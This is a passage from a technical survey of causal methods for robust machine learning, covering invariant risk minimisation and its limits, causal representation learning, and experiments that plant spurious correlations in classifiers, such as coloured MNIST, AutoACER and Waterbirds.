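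### Invariant risk minimisation

The cow-and-camel problem calls for a method that builds its own features. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for this purpose. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an output. The aim is to find a representation for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

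minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise R^e(w∘Φ) separately in each environment e

R^e is the average loss in environment e. If 80% of cows are on grass in one country and 90% in another, the best way to use "green" as a feature differs between them. A representation that includes "green" fails the condition if nothing else in the representation compensates.

This problem is hard to solve directly, because checking the condition means solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix the classifier at w = 1, so that Φ produces the output itself, and add a penalty:

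Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1} R^e(w·Φ)‖²]

The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment would change if all the outputs were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. If this slope is zero in every environment, a small rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them. In the linear example, the predictor with weights of 1/2 has a slope of 0 under training conditions. If the noise in X₂ rises to variance 3, the slope is 1, since multiplying the outputs by 0.75 would now reduce the error. A large λ penalizes such a predictor heavily, while λ = 0 gives standard training.

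Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard technical conditions, minimising the loss in the worst training environment amounts to ordinary training with some environments weighted more heavily than others. This does not give the same protection in their example, where it never leads to dropping X₂ because X₂ improves the predictions in all the training environments.

Invariant risk minimisation is less conservative than invariant causal prediction. Given environments A and B from the table above, it selects the predictor with both variables, since this passes the test and has an error of 0.5 instead of 1 in each environment. That predictor's error rises to 2.0 when someone sets X₂ independently. Adding a third training environment in which the noise in X₂ has variance 3 solves the problem, because X₁ is then the only useful linear predictor that passes. The method therefore depends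 on training environments that disturb the non-causal features as well as the causal ones.

### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear data and sufficiently diverse environments, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments. Their proof requires more environments as the number of input dimensions grows. They hoped far fewer would be enough in practice, and acknowledged that they could not prove a similar result for nonlinear data.

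*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives the exact number of training environments the method needs in a simple model of classification. In this model, some features have the same relationship with the label everywhere, while the averages of other, "environmental" features vary between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of the features, then apart from degenerate cases, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features. With 50 environmental features, for example, it would need data from at least 51 hospitals.

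For example, suppose two background features average 3 and 1 for cows in one country and 1 and 3 in another. The averages for camels have the opposite signs, and every variance is 1. Each feature's average changes between countries, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both, so a rule that uses the sum passes as invariant. Adding the sum to the animal's shape also reduces the training loss. In a third country where the averages for cows are −2 and −2, the sum indicates the wrong animal almost every time. Training data from a country with cow averages of 2 and −1 would have shown that the rule is not invariant, since no combination of the two features has the same average for cows in all three training countries.

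For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that has almost no penalty but can still fail in new environments. On inputs close to the training environments, which include all but a tiny fraction of the training data, it uses only the invariant features. On all other inputs it behaves like the predictor that standard training would produce. The penalty is close to zero because these other inputs are so rare in training. In a sufficiently different environment they make up almost all the data, and if the environmental correlations have reversed there, the predictor is wrong nearly all the time. The same construction works against several later variants of the method. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, standard training could be expected to do just as well.

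This proves that the objective allows a bad predictor. Training might not find one, because gradient descent may well reach a less contrived solution. But a method that works only because of that tendency no longer has the causal guarantee that motivated it.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed a further gap between the ideal objective and the penalty used in practice in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). In their example, the label and two features are each 1 or −1. The stable feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The unstable one disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives half the average squared error, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

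| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal invariant risk minimisation | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version, very large λ | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version relies on the unstable feature even more than standard training does, because its penalty measures only whether rescaling the outputs would help. True invariance requires that no change to how the outputs are used would help. Some predictors meet the weaker condition but not the stronger one, and one of them has a lower training loss than the truly invariant predictor. Adding training environments makes no difference as long as the unstable feature disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each. All three trained predictors still give the same yes-or-no answers here, so the harm is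 that they are overconfident when the two features agree.

Kamath and colleagues also show that almost any two environments are enough for the ideal version to work if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of whatever distinguishes the environments (smooth enough that their values over a small range determine their values everywhere). Continuity alone is not enough, because the relationship could change direction just outside the range seen in training. With finite samples, however, even an invariant feature looks slightly different in each environment, so a strict test may reject everything except a constant output. Relaxing the test requires choosing λ, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to do that.

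Fokoué (2026) goes further in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that guarantees outside the training distribution always require causal structure, and that invariant risk minimisation recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. The proof of the first claim treats any feature with an invariant relationship to the target as causal, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. This conflicts with examples such as moonlight and tides, where a correlation is stable without being causal. The second claim depends almost entirely on what "diverse enough" means. In the nonlinear case, it could mean environments that cover almost everything the predictor will encounter.

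### Whether a robust agent must have a causal model

The methods above add causal assumptions to training, but some systems adapt to a wide range of tasks without being given a causal model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that performs optimally under a large enough set of shifts must have learned the causal model of its environment, and that a nearly optimal agent must have learned an approximation of it.

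The proof works by inferring the causal model from the agent's decisions. Take A and B from the earlier example, which are equal 80% of the time. An agent guesses B without seeing either variable and scores one point if it is right. Someone sets A to 1 with probability p and otherwise sets B to 0. If A causes B, then B = 1 with probability 0.8p, so the best guess changes from 0 to 1 when p passes 0.625. If a hidden coin drives both variables, then B = 1 with probability 0.5p, so guessing 1 is never better than guessing 0. An observer who varies p and notes where the agent's guess changes can calculate the effect of setting A, even if the agent never reports a probability. Richens and Everitt's algorithm does this for every variable that influences the score, using many mixtures of interventions, and recovers both the causal diagram and the probabilities.

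Imperfect agents reveal the same information less precisely. A decision's regret is the expected score the agent loses by not choosing the best option. If regret can reach 0.04 points, the agent's guess could change at any p from 0.6 to 0.65, and the observer's estimate of the 80% figure could lie between about 77% and 83%. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The recovered diagram may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

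The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under all mixtures of "local" interventions, which set or transform one variable without reference to the others. The interventions must cover every relevant variable, including those the agent cannot observe. The best decision must depend on the distribution of the environment, since otherwise the agent would not need to adapt. The theorem also allows exceptions of measure zero, such as a variable that affects only the spread of the score and not its average. Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the outcome through the environment. This condition holds for classifying an X-ray but not for choosing a treatment or steering a robot.

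Later work addresses this last restriction. The result holds "even under mediation", meaning for agents whose decisions change the environment, according to the title of a paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026). Richens and Everitt returned to the subject with two co-authors in *General agents contain world models* (2025), and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also studies what good performance implies about an agent.

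In the theorem, "learned" means only that someone could compute a causal model from the agent's decisions across all the shifts. The theorem does not show that the network contains anything resembling a causal diagram, or that the agent could answer a causal question posed in words. A table listing the right decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also uses a different standard of success from the minimax result. The causal predictor in the linear example applies one fixed rule everywhere, and its error under training conditions is 1.0, although 0.5 is achievable. An agent with no regret would use both variables under training conditions and drop X₂ when someone starts to set it independently. This requires knowing which shift has occurred and that X₂ is an effect of Y. Worst-case protection alone requires less causal knowledge, just the direct causes of Y and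 the function that links them to Y.

If the theorem applies, successful training may produce a causal model without anyone building it in. Training an ordinary network on a wide variety of shifts, and scoring it on how well it handles all of them, would then push it towards causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that this could help explain why systems trained on many domains acquire abilities they weren't trained for.

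This does not get around the causal hierarchy theorem. An agent trained on observational data from one source will fail under some of the shifts unless it happens to embody the right assumption. Richens and Everitt likewise conclude that systems that must adapt to changes in their inputs or labels can succeed only if their training data and built-in assumptions together determine the causal relationships. Under their theorem, a developer must therefore either supply the causal knowledge herself or provide training conditions varied enough to reveal it.

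## Finding causal variables in images and other raw data

Estimating a causal effect requires named variables, such as severity, drug and recovery. Photographs consist of pixels and sentences consist of tokens (words or parts of words), and neither are labelled with these variables. For example, a developer who wants to hold a photograph's background fixed must first identify the background from the pixels.

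Schölkopf and colleagues observe that most work on causality takes its variables as given, although choosing what to measure already takes a lot of prior knowledge. The missing step, which they call causal representation learning, is to discover high-level causal variables and the relations between them from low-level data. In the usual formalization, hidden variables Z, such as an animal's shape and the colour of the ground, influence one another according to a structural causal model. A mixing function f then turns them into the observation, X = f(Z). For a photograph, f represents the optics of the scene and the camera. The learner receives only X and trains an encoder, a network that estimates Z from X.

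A herd could be modelled as one variable or forty, and the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible. Variables that are too coarse can make a causal model impossible. Suppose A₁ causes B₁, and B₂ causes A₂. If we merge the As into one variable and the Bs into another, each merged variable causes the other, and standard causal diagrams don't allow such loops. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Closer Look at the Application of Causal Inference* that merging can break the assumptions of causal inference for network data, such as molecules or citations. They calculate that modelling one standard citation dataset exactly, without merging any variables, would take several thousand interventions.

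### Why observations alone are not enough

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that hidden variables cannot be recovered from observations without further assumptions, even when the variables are independent and there are no causal relations to work out. An example with two Gaussian (bell-curve) variables shows why.

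Suppose each image shows a disc whose brightness Z₁ and size Z₂ are independent Gaussian variables, measured on scales where each has mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two blends of them:

W₁ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2 and W₂ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

A scatter plot of Z₁ against Z₂ is a round cloud, and taking the blends rotates it by 45 degrees, which leaves it looking the same. W₁ and W₂ are therefore also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A mixing function that first rotates W back into Z and then draws the disc produces the same images with the same probabilities, so an encoder that outputs brightness and size fits the data no better than one that outputs the two blends. But the blends are poor variables for causal purposes, because raising the brightness by 1 changes both of them by about 0.7.

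The theorem extends this to any two or more independent variables with a probability density. Infinitely many invertible transformations keep the distribution the same while making every new variable depend on every old one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help. The causal hierarchy theorem concerned effects among known variables, but here the data do not even determine what the variables are.

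Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate the hidden factors. The random starting values and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers could not tell which ones without labels for the true factors. The theorem is consistent with such successes, since a method's design may happen to suit the images.

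### What interventions add

Suppose somebody intervenes on the disc's brightness, raising its variance from 1 to 4, and leaves its size alone. Brightness and size remain independent, but the variance of each blend rises to 2.5 and the two blends become correlated, with a coefficient of 0.6. A learner that assumes the intervention changed only one variable can therefore reject the blends. Without that assumption it could not, because somebody might have intervened on both blends together.

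A theorem from von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, covers a much more general case, in which the causal relations and the mixing function may both be nonlinear. The mixing function must be smooth and must give different images for different hidden values. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list six further requirements:

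- Each intervention changes the mechanism of exactly one hidden variable.
- The intervention is "hard", meaning that it cuts the variable off from its usual causes.
- Each hidden variable has two such interventions, and their data come as a matched pair.
- The two interventions in a pair give the variable sufficiently different distributions.
- The samples within each environment are independent of one another.
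- The learner knows how many hidden variables there are.

The pairs are useful because everything except the target variable works the same way in both environments. Suppose one intervention gives brightness a mean of 0 and the other a mean of 2, with variance 1 in each, and we train a classifier to tell which environment an image came from. The best possible classifier's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds it gives for the second environment, equal 2 × brightness − 2. The disc's size does not affect them, even if brightness affects size. The classifier therefore isolates brightness without anyone labelling it. If the interventions were not hard, the log-odds could also depend on whatever causes brightness.

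The theorem guarantees recovery up to the order of the variables and a smooth, invertible transformation of each one separately. For example, the first output might be size on a reversed scale and the second 2 × brightness − 2, but no output mixes the two. This is enough to hold brightness fixed, but identifying which output represents brightness or setting it to a particular physical value requires extra information.

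These conditions are hard to meet outside a laboratory. A scene with 50 hidden variables would need 100 interventional environments, each changing one variable. But two hospitals usually differ in their scanners, patients and procedures all at once.

Acartürk and colleagues prove a weaker result for interventions that may change several variables at once and need not be hard or come in pairs. They show that the affected variables can be recovered as a block. The outputs for the block contain all the information about its members and none about other variables, but they may mix the members together. The block must include every direct cause of its members, and the interventions must be varied enough, which requires at least as many environments as the block has variables.

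To remove a shortcut, a developer may only need to recover a block of variables. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that score a chatbot's answers. If the developer records a suspect attribute, such as answer length, and this attribute affects the hidden variables in a sufficiently rich way, the method can recover the variables independent of it as a block. A scorer that receives only this block cannot use length. But the method treats everything that depends on length as spurious, so if complete answers tend to be longer, it also discards completeness, even if that is why people prefer them.

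Ng and colleagues also prove a version of their result for cases where nobody has recorded the suspect attribute. It recovers the variables that influence all of several human raters, assuming, among other things, that the ratings depend linearly on the hidden variables. It would also keep any bias that all the raters share, because nothing in the data would distinguish that bias from a good reason for a rating.

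### A test in a light tunnel

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a physical apparatus whose true variables they controlled. The apparatus is a closed chamber containing a coloured light source, a camera, several light sensors and two rotating polarisers, filters that dim the light according to the angle between them. The five true variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The researchers chose how these variables depended on one another, so the experiment tests only the methods' assumptions about the mixing function.

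The images contain the necessary information, since an ordinary network trained with labels could reliably recover all five settings. The experimenters also built a simulator of the tunnel that produced noise-free images and sensor readings, and ran each method on both real and simulated data. The table gives averages over five runs for two of the methods.

| | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Simulator |
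|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: correlation with the true variables | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive method: errors in the causal diagram | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: fit to the matching variable (R²) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest fit to a wrong variable (R²) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Buchholz and colleagues (2023) proved an identifiability theorem for the contrastive method. The theorem assumes linear causal relations with Gaussian noise and an intervention on each variable, and the experimenters met these conditions. The theorem also covers a nonlinear mixing function, but the software assumes that this function adds no noise. In the real tunnel, the light source flickers and the sensors add noise. The method did fairly well on the simulator but failed on the real images, where its five runs produced very different causal diagrams. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method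 is highly sensitive to noise, and suggest that noise makes the interventions harder to detect.

CITRIS learns from sequences of images and a record of which variable was intervened on at each step. It also failed on the simulator, so noise cannot fully explain the failure, and Gamella and colleagues could not establish the cause.

The remaining method compares different measurements of the same scene to find the variables they share. It recovered the light's colour from the images and the light sensors together. It failed to recover the polariser angles from the images and the angle sensors, although those sensors report the angles almost directly. The part of the network that processed images had not learned the angles, whereas a network with the same architecture learned them when trained with labels. This suggests that the failure came from the training objective or the optimisation,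 not from a lack of information in the images.

Gamella and colleagues took reasonable care to rule out their own mistakes. They reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers, tried many training settings and got help from the developers of two of the methods. However, they left out a step that the developers of CITRIS had used to choose between trained models, because it requires the true variables. After discussions with Locatello and others, they corrected a statement about one of the metrics and clarified that different settings produce different images. Their abstract in the conference proceedings had reported that all three methods fail to recover the variables, and the corrected version says that the methods do not recover them consistently.

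Three methods are a small sample, and Gamella and colleagues favoured methods with available code. Still, the tunnel is much simpler than a street or a hospital ward, so a method that fails in the tunnel can hardly be trusted in either of those settings.

### Simulated robots and videos in 2026

Researchers continue to report high scores on simulated data. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports an R² of 0.989 for recovering the hidden factors of a standard set of computer-generated images. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.95 with the true variables on synthetic data, but uses real data only to test forecasting. Real datasets rarely come with labels for the true causal factors, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation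 Learning* (2026) notes, so recovery usually can't be tested directly on them.

Scores are much lower when the simulated scenes are not tailored to a method. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) reports that four existing methods reached correlations of only 0.13 to 0.44 on videos of falling objects from CausalVerse, a benchmark of realistic simulated scenes. In another CausalVerse scene, of a cylinder and a spring, MBZUAI's *Causality meets reality* found that recovery improved markedly when the data included as many environments as the theory requires, and became much worse when the environment labels were corrupted. These results support the theorems and suggest that a lack of suitable data is a large part of the problem.

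Acartürk and colleagues tried to recover the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from images taken by two cameras. When the data met all six requirements of the earlier theorem, their method needed no labels for training, though they later used 1,000 labelled examples to convert its outputs into angles. They describe its accuracy as comparable to that of a supervised network trained on labels for 5% of the dataset. Averaging their squared errors over the joints gives a typical error of about 19 degrees for their method and 16 for that network. The same calculation gives about 22 degrees for a supervised network trained with 1% of the labels and 4 for one trained with all of them.

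They then used videos in which several joints moved at once and successive frames were strongly correlated, which violates the assumptions of even their weaker theorem. The network compressed each scene into 32 numbers, and the training penalty pushed information about the joints into a chosen block of them. The penalty raised the share of variation in the joint angles explained by that block from 23% to 61%, but lowered the share explained by all 32 numbers from 77% to 67%. The experiment did not test whether the method could separate one joint from another.

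Recovered variables should also allow correct predictions about interventions. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* describes such a test on a simulated robot. A model built on the learned variables predicted the direction of the response to new control inputs but underestimated the immediate effect. A model that used the robot's true state generally predicted that effect more accurately.

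Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, avoid much of the recovery problem by naming the variables in advance and labelling their values in the training images, so their system has to learn only the causal diagram and the mechanisms. In a simulated domino scene, it found the correct diagram after 1,800 images from interventions, whereas the same number of additional observational images left the direction of six arrows undecided. Its diagram was correct in two of eight task settings and had between four and nine errors in the others, so a network trained with labelled variables may still get the relations between them wrong.

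## Experiments that plant a spurious correlation in a classifier

Real datasets rarely label their causal factors, so it is also hard to tell whether a remedy has removed a shortcut. Researchers get round this by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a feature, such as a colour or a background, to each training example and decide how often it matches the label. They then train a classifier and test it on data where the match is weaker, absent or reversed. Because they know which feature they planted, they know which answers a classifier should give if it doesn't rely on that feature. These experiments are less realistic because a planted feature is usually simple and has a name. Several of the remedies below need someone to name the feature.

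### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built the best-known experiment of this kind in 2019 from the MNIST handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, but reversed the colour for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A rule based only on the digit's shape would therefore be at most about 75% accurate in every environment, while a rule based only on colour would be 80% and 90% accurate in the training environments and 10% accurate in the test environment.

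| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Without the flipped labels, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a network could reach zero error by ignoring colour. The flips make shape, which is a cause of the label, a worse predictor than colour, which is an effect of it. Across the two training environments combined, colour matches the label 85% of the time. When shape and colour predict different labels, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows colour. In the test environment, that rule is right only 10% of the time.

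Arjovsky and colleagues reported a test accuracy of about 17% for standard training and about 67% for invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Random guessing would give 50%.

This is a large improvement, but it took some tuning. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a later method, notes that the settings came from a random search over 50 trials. They gave the invariance penalty a weight of about 91,000, after a warm-up of 190 of the 501 training rounds. Kamath and colleagues also tried the reverse problem, with colour as the stable feature and shape as the unstable one. The two problems are identical in theory, but the practical version of the method failed more clearly on the reversed one. Its success on the original task may therefore depend partly on how the network happens to process colours and shapes.

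Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, attribute part of the problem to the invariance condition, because a predictor that uses only some of the causes can satisfy it in the training environments and then fail when a missing cause shifts. They add a second set of features to capture what is specific to each environment, and require the two sets to be independent among examples with the same label. Coloured digits meet this requirement because colour is independent of shape within one environment and one label. They report average accuracy close to that of rival methods and better accuracy in the worst environment.

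### AutoACER's estimates of causal effects

AutoACER, the 2023 method from Kumar and colleagues, is a more direct test of causal-effect modelling than invariant risk minimisation, which does not estimate any effects. AutoACER estimates them in Stage 1, and in Stage 2 it penalises the classifier for deviating from those estimates.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the data determine these effects in two situations. In one, the label depends only on the input, as when an annotator reads a tweet and judges its mood. The effect of an attribute then follows from

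P(y | do(a)) = Σ_x P(y | x) P(x | do(a))

This averages the label probabilities over inputs in which someone has set the attribute to a. The developer needs a way to produce these inputs, such as rotating an image or having a language model rewrite a sentence. In the other situation, the developer has recorded every attribute that affects the label, and the adjustment formula applies. Neither proof covers a hidden factor that influences the attribute and also influences the label by some route outside the input.

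A developer may not know which situation applies, so AutoACER uses general-purpose estimators. The simpler estimator trains a network to predict the label from the input and the attribute, then averages how much the prediction changes when the attribute switches from 0 to 1. A more elaborate estimator adds a second output to the network to help correct for differences between examples with and without the attribute.

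The three main datasets each come in several versions, with weaker and stronger correlations:

- **Syn-Text** consists of artificial sentences. Fruit or flower words represent a real cause of the label, and words of praise or criticism represent a confounder. Film genres, dark or light, represent a spurious attribute that tracks the confounder. A harder version leaves the confounder out of the sentences and the records, although it still affects the label.
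- **MNIST34** contains images of 3s and 4s in red or green. The label depends on the combination of digit and colour, and the planted attribute is a 90-degree rotation.
- **Twitter-AAE** consists of 10,000 real tweets with positive or negative sentiment. The attribute is the author's race, which software infers from dialect. GPT-3.5 rewrote tweets in the other dialect to provide counterfactual examples.

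Kumar and colleagues published the probabilities behind Syn-Text, so we can calculate the raw differences in label rates. The confounder raises the probability of label 1 by 69 percentage points and the real cause raises it by 29. If the spurious attribute matches the confounder 90% of the time, the label rates with and without that attribute differ by 0.69 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.55. The table compares these raw differences with the Stage 1 estimates made with the confounder hidden. The ranges cover four estimator variants.

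| Spurious attribute matches confounder | Raw difference in label rates | Estimated effect of spurious attribute (truth: 0) | Estimated effect of real cause (truth: 0.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.49 to 0.58 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.29 to 0.31 |

At 90%, the estimated effect of an attribute with no true effect was 0.49 to 0.58. That is roughly the raw difference, so the causal estimators removed almost none of the confounding. This is expected, because the data contained no information about the confounder. When the data included the confounder, the estimates at 90% fell to between 0.05 and 0.20.

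The estimates for the tweets can be wrong for a different reason. The label depends only on the text, so the effect of race is identifiable, and Kumar and colleagues expect it to be zero. The estimates were 0.01 to 0.03 when race and sentiment were uncorrelated, but 0.31 to 0.40 when they matched 99% of the time. Identifiability guarantees a correct estimate only with unlimited data. At 99%, very few tweets break the pattern, so the network that estimates the effect may rely on the same shortcut as an ordinary classifier.

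In MNIST34, changing a 3 to a 4 flips the label of every image, half from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0. The digit's average effect is therefore exactly zero, and so is the colour's, although together they determine the label. A developer who treated a zero average effect as a sign of a spurious attribute would wrongly discard both. The published estimates for this dataset cover only the rotation.

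### Why reliance fell when the estimates were wrong

Stage 2 trains the classifier f to minimise the average of

L_task(f(x), y) + R · Σ_i [f(x) − f(x′_i) − T_i]²

L_task is the ordinary loss, x′_i is a copy of the input with attribute i changed, T_i is the estimated effect of that attribute, and R sets the strength of the penalty. Kumar and colleagues use two measures. Average group accuracy is the mean of two accuracies, one on examples where the attribute matches the label and one on examples where it does not. A classifier that scores 95% on the matching examples and 55% on the others has an average group accuracy of 75%. The second measure, ΔProb, is how much the classifier's output probability changes when only the attribute changes, so it is zero for a classifier that ignores the attribute.

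AutoACER lowered ΔProb on all three datasets compared with standard training. It also had the best average group accuracy on Syn-Text with the hidden confounder, where its estimates were worst. Kumar and colleagues then replaced the estimated effect with values they chose, up to 1, the largest possible effect. Even then, ΔProb on Syn-Text stayed near zero for some penalty strengths.

They suggest that a theorem may explain this. The theorem concerns a linear classifier on top of a fixed representation in which each attribute has its own separate features, and it uses a different penalty, R · Σ_i ‖w_i‖ / |T_i|. Here w_i is the classifier's weight on attribute i and T_i is the attribute's estimated effect, so weights on attributes with small estimated effects are penalized more heavily. Suppose there is one causal attribute and one spurious one, and the squares of the weights must add up to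 1. If the causal attribute has the larger estimated effect, the best classifier ignores the spurious attribute when R is large enough, even if the estimates themselves are far off.

For example, suppose the estimates are 0.3 for the cause and 0.1 for the spurious attribute. Leaving out R, the penalty is 3.3 for a classifier that uses only the cause, 10 for one that uses only the spurious attribute, and 8.7 for one with weights of 0.8 on the cause and 0.6 on the spurious attribute. If the spurious estimate is 0.5 instead, the penalty for using only the cause is still 3.3, but the penalty for using only the spurious attribute falls to 2, so a strong penalty favours the wrong classifier. With more than two attributes, the theorem shows only that, under a condition on the sizes of the estimates, the objective ranks the best cause-only classifier above one particular classifier that uses every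 attribute.

The theorem does not explain the Syn-Text results well, because the ranking was wrong whenever the spurious attribute matched the confounder at least 80% of the time. At 90%, the estimate was 0.49 to 0.58 for the spurious attribute and 0.29 to 0.32 for the real cause.

A likelier explanation is the penalty in the Stage 2 formula. As printed, it compares f(x) − f(x′) with the same target T whichever way the attribute changed. Suppose the output rises by d when the attribute goes from 0 to 1. The difference is then d for examples that started at 1 and −d for examples that started at 0. If each kind makes up half the data, as in Syn-Text, the average penalty is

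½(d − T)² + ½(−d − T)² = d² + T²

This is smallest at d = 0 for any T. If the software follows the printed formula, the penalty suppresses the classifier's response to any balanced attribute, and the Stage 1 estimate hardly matters. In the test with hand-picked targets, Kumar and colleagues also used a score that rewarded low ΔProb to choose which trained model to report.

If this explanation is right, the experiments are good evidence for penalising a classifier's response to a named attribute, but weak evidence that estimating causal effects helps. Kumar and colleagues focused on spurious attributes. A better test would use an attribute with a real effect and check whether the classifier keeps a response of the right size. The penalty also trains the classifier on the same kind of edited inputs that ΔProb uses, which makes the fall in ΔProb less surprising. The classifier might still respond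 to signs of race that GPT-3.5's rewriting left in place.

### Tweets, and training on edited copies

On the tweets, AutoACER had the lowest ΔProb but about the same accuracy as standard training. Kumar and colleagues don't explain this directly, but they remark elsewhere that the spurious correlation may be weak compared with the link between wording and sentiment. A classifier that relied only slightly on race would gain little accuracy from relying on it less. ΔProb can also fall without changing the classifier's answers. For example, if rewriting a tweet lowers the output from 0.85 to 0.75 after standard training, but only to 0.80 after AutoACER, the classifier calls the tweet positive in every case.

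Counterfactual data augmentation, a simpler method, did raise accuracy on the tweets. It adds the edited copies to the training data with their original labels and needs no effect estimates. With a flipped copy of every example, the attribute is equally common under each label, so it no longer helps predict the label. But ΔProb on the tweets was higher than with standard training, so the gain in accuracy can't have come from ignoring race.

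Kumar and colleagues tried to find out where the gain came from. It disappeared when they halved the original data before adding the copies, but remained when they kept the full augmented set and used a random half of it in each round. Both cases had the same number of training steps, so longer training is not the main cause. The extra variety in the text may be, but they leave the question open. Combining the edited copies with AutoACER's penalty gave both higher accuracy and a lower ΔProb than standard training.

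On another dataset, where the task is to detect toxic language in online comments, the two methods had similar accuracy, and both were more accurate than standard training. ΔProb was low for every method, at most about 0.10, and AutoACER reduced it to almost zero.

AutoACER has three requirements that limit where a developer can use it:

- Someone must name the suspect attributes and record them for the training data. The method ranks candidates but does not discover them.
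- It needs counterfactual examples that change the attribute and nothing else. This is easy for a rotation and hard for a dialect. In one published example, GPT-3.5 rewrote a tweet about a meal at Cracker Barrel and added a hashtag about craving the restaurant, which could change the sentiment as well as the dialect.
- The label must not come before the input. Kumar and colleagues offer no guarantee when the label generates the input, as when a disease produces the shadows on an X-ray. Coloured digits also fall outside the guarantee, because the label determines the colour.

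AutoACER's main advantage over earlier methods of detecting spurious attributes is that it does not have to label each attribute as either causal or spurious. One earlier method, from Mouli and Ribeiro, scores every subset of the attributes and treats the lowest-scoring subset as spurious. On Syn-Text with strong correlations and a hidden confounder, it labelled the real cause spurious. AutoACER's estimate of that cause's effect was close to the true value of 0.29 throughout.

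### Balancing the groups

Other remedies rely on the few training examples that break the pattern, rather than on effect estimates or edited copies. They are usually tested on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report that the background matches the bird in two groups of 3,498 and 1,057 training images and doesn't match it in two groups of 184 and 56. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images but wrong on every mismatched one. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

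Worst-group training targets this number directly. It groups the training examples by label and background, then gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. The best-known version, Group DRO, dates from 2019. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) cite a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for it on Waterbirds in *Spawrious*. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice, a variant that needs fewer group labels, trains one network, then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, in the hope that these are the ones where the shortcut fails.

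Kirichenko and colleagues point out that all these methods, even the variants that infer the groups, are tuned on validation data with plenty of mismatched examples, so somebody must already have found and labelled some. They also cite 2021 work in which carefully tuned resampling or reweighting of the data was competitive with more elaborate methods.

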